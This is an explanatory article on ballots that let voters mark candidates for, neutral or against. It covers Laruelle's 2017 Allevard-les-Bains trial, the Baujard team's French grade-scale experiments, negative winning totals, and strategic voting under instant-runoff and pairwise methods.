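Felsenthal found that when others may abstain, an individual voter is more likely to be strongly decisive under the combined rule, for example by being able to break a tie for first place, but also more likely to make no difference at all. He gave another reason to prefer the combined rule, which is that people may get psychological satisfaction from voting against a candidate instead of just withholding support.

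### The wish to vote "no"

That satisfaction is central to Hillinger's case. He thinks voters want to be able to vote directly against someone, and that many are neutral about some candidates, a view they cannot express on an approval ballot. He points to committees, where members sometimes abstain even though they have turned up and know that their votes matter. He cites Venice as a precedent, where electors in some elections for doge, the head of the republic, had three balls, for favour, opposition and doubt.

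Some French voters have taken the trouble to express rejection even when it had no effect on the result. Laruelle notes that about four million people went to the polls for the 2017 presidential runoff and cast a blank or invalid vote. She reads the rise in such votes between the two rounds as a sign that voters were dissatisfied with the finalists. These voters do not necessarily oppose elections. *Voting against or against voting?* distinguishes people who see voting as a way to act against a party, politician or policy from people who oppose voting itself, and argues that earlier research often did not.

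Laruelle tested a ballot with a "no" option during the first round of that election, on 23 April 2017, in the Alpine town of Allevard-les-Bains. After people voted, volunteers invited them to mark each of the 11 candidates "in favour", "neutral" or "against". The ballot stated that leaving a candidate blank would count as a vote against. Of the 2,308 voters, 859 took part and 850 cast valid ballots.

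The average participant voted for 2.3 candidates and against 5.7, and was neutral on 3. The votes against include blanks, so the figure may overstate how often people deliberately rejected someone. Only 45 participants supported one candidate and gave all the others the same lower mark, which is all the official ballot would have let them express. One participant told the organisers that "with this ballot we can at last vote with the heart".

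#### Neutral marks and Macron

Of the 850 participants, 735 used the neutral mark at least once. Laruelle takes this as evidence against Felsenthal's claim that rational voters would never abstain. It is good evidence that people like having a middle option, but not as good about strategy, because the ballots could not affect the election and nobody lost anything by using a weaker mark.

Voters probably gave many of the neutral marks because they didn't know the candidates. Neutral marks made up about 19 percent of the marks for the five main candidates and 33 percent of those for the other six. Jean Lassalle, a minor candidate, received 325 neutral marks, while Marine Le Pen received 78.

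But some participants used the neutral mark as a lesser-evil voter would. Laruelle found that 446 participants gave Emmanuel Macron a better mark than Le Pen, although only 303 voted in his favour. At least 143 people, about one in six, must therefore have marked Macron neutral and Le Pen against. On an approval ballot, they could have recorded that preference only by approving Macron. Some may have been indifferent to him, but the three-level ballot let all of them put him above Le Pen without supporting him.

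Laruelle also randomly assigned participants one of three ballots, on which each vote against subtracted half a point, one point or two points from the candidate's score. The average number of votes against was 5.6, 5.7 and 5.7, respectively. At a public meeting before the election, one resident had asked why anyone should vote differently just because the number of points changed.

Laruelle had thought that people might use the "against" mark less when it counted more heavily against a candidate. But in a large election, a purely instrumental voter would give every candidate either the top or the bottom mark, however far apart those marks were, as long as the same candidates were in contention. The stable averages are therefore consistent with both strategic and expressive voting, while the frequent neutral marks fit only expressive voting, at least for candidates the voter knew something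 about.

*Voter Autrement 2017 for French Presidential Election* (Bouveret, Blanch and colleagues) describes an online experiment that could help separate the motives. Its 37,739 participants tried two approval or graded ballots, drawn at random from a set that included a −1, 0, +1 scale. They were also asked to place each candidate on a slider from hostile to favourable, which did not count towards any result. Researchers can use the data to look for people who were hostile to a candidate but still gave that candidate a middle or top grade. Participants were volunteers and could take part more than once, so the data are better suited to studying patterns within ballots than to estimating national opinion.

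### How a minus sign changes the grades

French voters in 2012 used a scale of 2, 1, 0 differently from one of +1, 0, −1, although the two are equivalent in theory. *How voters use grade scales in evaluative voting* (Baujard, Gavrel and colleagues, 2017) compared them during the first round of that year's presidential election. Participants in Saint-Étienne graded the ten candidates 0, 1 or 2, and those in Louvigny graded them −1, 0 or 1. All participants also filled in an approval ballot. The researchers weighted the ballots to match the official national vote.

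With one point added to the Louvigny grades to align the two scales, the average grade was 0.82 in Louvigny and 0.56 in Saint-Étienne. Part of the gap arose because a blank counted as 0 in both places, but 0 was the middle grade in Louvigny and the lowest in Saint-Étienne. Candidates whom voters skipped therefore received a higher adjusted grade in Louvigny.

To avoid this problem, Baujard and colleagues looked only at the grades voters gave to candidates they also approved. In Louvigny, 73 percent of voters gave +1 to every candidate they approved. In Saint-Étienne, 53 percent approved at least one candidate they graded only 1, the middle grade. The researchers conclude that people are reluctant to approve a candidate without also giving them a positive grade, and the Louvigny scale had only one positive grade.

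On a scale of +1, 0, −1, the middle grade is supposed to let a voter help B, the lesser evil, without appearing to support B. But if voters feel that a 0 doesn't help B, those who want to help will give +1, which will look as much like an endorsement as an approval does. The scale of 2, 1, 0 seems to leave more room for lukewarm help, since a 1 is still a positive number.

The minus sign also affected some candidates much more than others. *Who's Favored by Evaluative Voting* (Baujard, Igersheim and colleagues, 2014), an earlier paper on the same experiment, distinguishes "exclusive" candidates, who arouse strong feelings for and against, from "inclusive" ones, whom many people like at least a little. Le Pen and Nicolas Sarkozy were exclusive. Once the researchers had lined up the two scales, these two candidates' grades hardly differed between them, while every other candidate's average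 rose significantly.

Le Pen fell from fifth place on the scale without negative grades to eighth on the scale with them. The minor candidates Eva Joly, Philippe Poutou and Nicolas Dupont-Aignan passed her. In Louvigny, 23 percent of voters gave her the top grade and 57 percent gave her −1, compared with 11 percent and 40 percent for Poutou. Baujard and colleagues calculated that she would have finished ahead of all the minor candidates again only if the top grade had been worth at least 7.5 points instead of one.

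Blanks explain only some of the minor candidates' gains. A blank could never count as a top grade, yet Joly's share of top grades rose from 8 percent to 20 percent. However, the comparison is between two towns, and weighting by official vote cannot remove every difference between their voters.

#### The 2017 test

*Some regrettable grading scale effects under different versions of evaluative voting* (Baujard, Igersheim and Lebon, 2020) dealt with both weaknesses. During the 2017 election, 1,016 participants at two polling stations in Strasbourg each received one of four graded ballots at random. Two of the ballots had three grades and two had four, and one ballot in each pair included a negative grade. This time a blank always counted as the lowest grade, and this rule was printed on the ballots.

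Negative grades again helped minor candidates and hurt polarising ones, though the researchers found that the harm was mostly an indirect result of the minor candidates' gains. A candidate left ungraded now received the lowest grade, so voters must have deliberately given little-known candidates something higher. Many apparently saw −1 as an accusation and did not want to give it to someone they had nothing against.

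Baujard and colleagues also object that it is unfair for voters who use only the extreme grades to have more influence than those who use the full scale to describe their opinions. Longer scales widen this gap. On a three-level ballot, a voter who gives A +1, B 0 and C −1 has a full say between A and C. But a voter who likes nobody much and gives A 0, B −1 and C −1 has only half a say between A and either rival. Voters who try to grade honestly can lose influence this way without realising it.

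Another drawback of a finer scale is that voters use it less consistently. In the 2012 experiment, 3 to 4 percent of participants with three grades contradicted their own approval ballot by grading an unapproved candidate above an approved one, compared with 9 percent of those with grades from 0 to 20. Two-thirds of the grades on the 0-to-20 scale were 0, 5, 10, 15 or 20, so many voters made little use of the numbers in between.

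### Winners below zero and candidates nobody knows

One objection to negative marks is that the winner can have a negative total. The Allevard results show how this could happen. The table gives the marks for six of the 11 candidates and the totals under two of the rules Laruelle tested.

| Candidate | In favour | Neutral | Against | Total if "against" costs 1 | Total if "against" costs 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
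| Mélenchon | 401 | 177 | 272 | +129 | −143 |
| Hamon | 322 | 247 | 281 | +41 | −240 |
| Macron | 303 | 215 | 332 | −29 | −361 |
| Fillon | 146 | 83 | 621 | −475 | −1,096 |
| Cheminade | 31 | 297 | 522 | −491 | −1,013 |
| Le Pen | 131 | 78 | 641 | −510 | −1,151 |

Jean-Luc Mélenchon wins under both rules, but his total is negative when votes against count double. His supporters were overrepresented in the experiment, so the table doesn't show how France would have voted. In the 2012 experiment, weighted to match the national vote, seven of the ten candidates had negative averages on the scale from −1 to 1, including Sarkozy, who reached the official runoff.

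A negative total doesn't necessarily mean that voters chose badly. Under Felsenthal's formula, a candidate who wins an approval election with 45 approvals from 100 voters would have a total of −10 from the same electorate. A negative total could still weaken the winner's authority, and opponents would certainly quote it. People who want a "no" mark because it makes rejection visible have to accept that this includes the rejection of winners.

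A more serious objection is that an unknown candidate might win because nobody bothers to vote against them. In Allevard, Jacques Cheminade received 31 votes in favour to Le Pen's 131. He still finished ahead of her when votes for and against counted equally, even though blanks counted against him.

Alcantud and Laruelle give an example with two candidates and six voters. One candidate gets one vote in favour and five neutral votes, while the other gets three in favour and three against. The first wins with a net score of +1 to 0, though the second has three times as many supporters. If votes in favour counted double, the second would win by 3 to 2.

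They use this case to explain why the equal-weight rule is special. They prove that it is the only rule that meets three conditions. First, if only one person votes, the rule elects the candidates that person approves, or those they are neutral about if they approve nobody. Second, if two groups of voters would each elect some of the same candidates, the combined electorate elects exactly those shared candidates. Third, if every candidate has as many votes for as against, all of them tie. The third condition rules out giving extra weight to votes in favour, and it means that a candidate who divides the electorate evenly does no better than one whom everybody ignores.

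Lesser-evil voting could make this problem worse. Suppose 50 people support A, 50 support C, and hardly anyone knows Z. Under negative voting, 20 people on each side vote for their favourite and the other 30 vote against the opposing side's candidate. A and C each finish on −10, so Z wins with a score of zero, having received no votes for or against.

Approval voting would also elect Z if people cast the matching ballots. The 60 people who voted against a rival would instead approve their favourite and Z, giving Z 60 approvals and A and C 50 each. But they would have to mark Z's name, and many might hesitate to approve a stranger. Under negative voting, they can help Z without thinking about Z. Reluctance to mark a name stops some voters from approving a lesser evil, but it also gives some protection against electing a candidate by accident.

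Supporters of negative marks expect them to improve campaigns. Laruelle argues that candidates would have to win over their own supporters and also persuade the rest of the electorate not to vote against them. The Allevard trial can't test that claim, because the candidates were campaigning under the official rule. The ballot has had at least one small practical use, in June 2017, when the nearby town of Crolles let residents choose the names of two new neighbourhoods by voting for and against the options.

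### Ranking the candidates instead

A ranked ballot lets the voter put A above B and B above C without approving or rejecting anyone, so it doesn't show that the voter finds B unacceptable. Whether the voter can safely rank A first depends on the counting method.

Under instant-runoff voting, officials eliminate the candidate with the fewest first choices and transfer those ballots to the next candidate on each, repeating this until someone has a majority. Consider an example from Hillinger, in which 35 voters rank A, B, C, another 20 rank B, C, A, and 30 rank C, B, A. B would beat either rival one-to-one but has the fewest first choices and goes out first. B's 20 ballots move to C, who beats A by 50 to 35. (Hillinger mistakenly gives the final round to A.)

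A's supporters helped elect their least-liked candidate by ranking A first. If 11 of them had put B first, A would have had 24 first choices, B 31 and C 30. A would have been eliminated instead, and B would have beaten C by 55 to 30. Under approval voting, all 35 could have stopped C by approving both A and B, without placing B above A.

Pairwise methods avoid this problem by comparing every two candidates on all the ballots, which gives each voter a full say in every contest. They also work with three-level ballots. Laruelle counted the Allevard ballots this way, treating a neutral mark for Macron and a mark against Le Pen as one full vote for Macron over Le Pen. The limit of half a say in each contest comes from adding up the grades, not from having only three of them.

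But under pairwise methods, voters can gain from a different kind of false ballot. Suppose 46 voters rank A, B, C, another 44 rank B, A, C, and 10 rank C, B, A. B beats A by 54 to 46 and C by 90 to 10, so B should win. Now suppose A's supporters falsely rank B last, voting A, C, B. C then beats B by 56 to 44, while A still beats C by 90 to 10 and B still beats A by 54 to 46, so no candidate beats both rivals. If the rule breaks this cycle by electing the candidate whose worst defeat is narrowest, A wins.

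A's supporters get their favourite elected by ranking C, whom they fear, above B, whom they merely dislike, which is the reverse of a lesser-evil vote. But if B's supporters also rank C second, C beats A by 54 to 46 and B by 56 to 44, and wins outright, although 90 of the 100 voters like C least.
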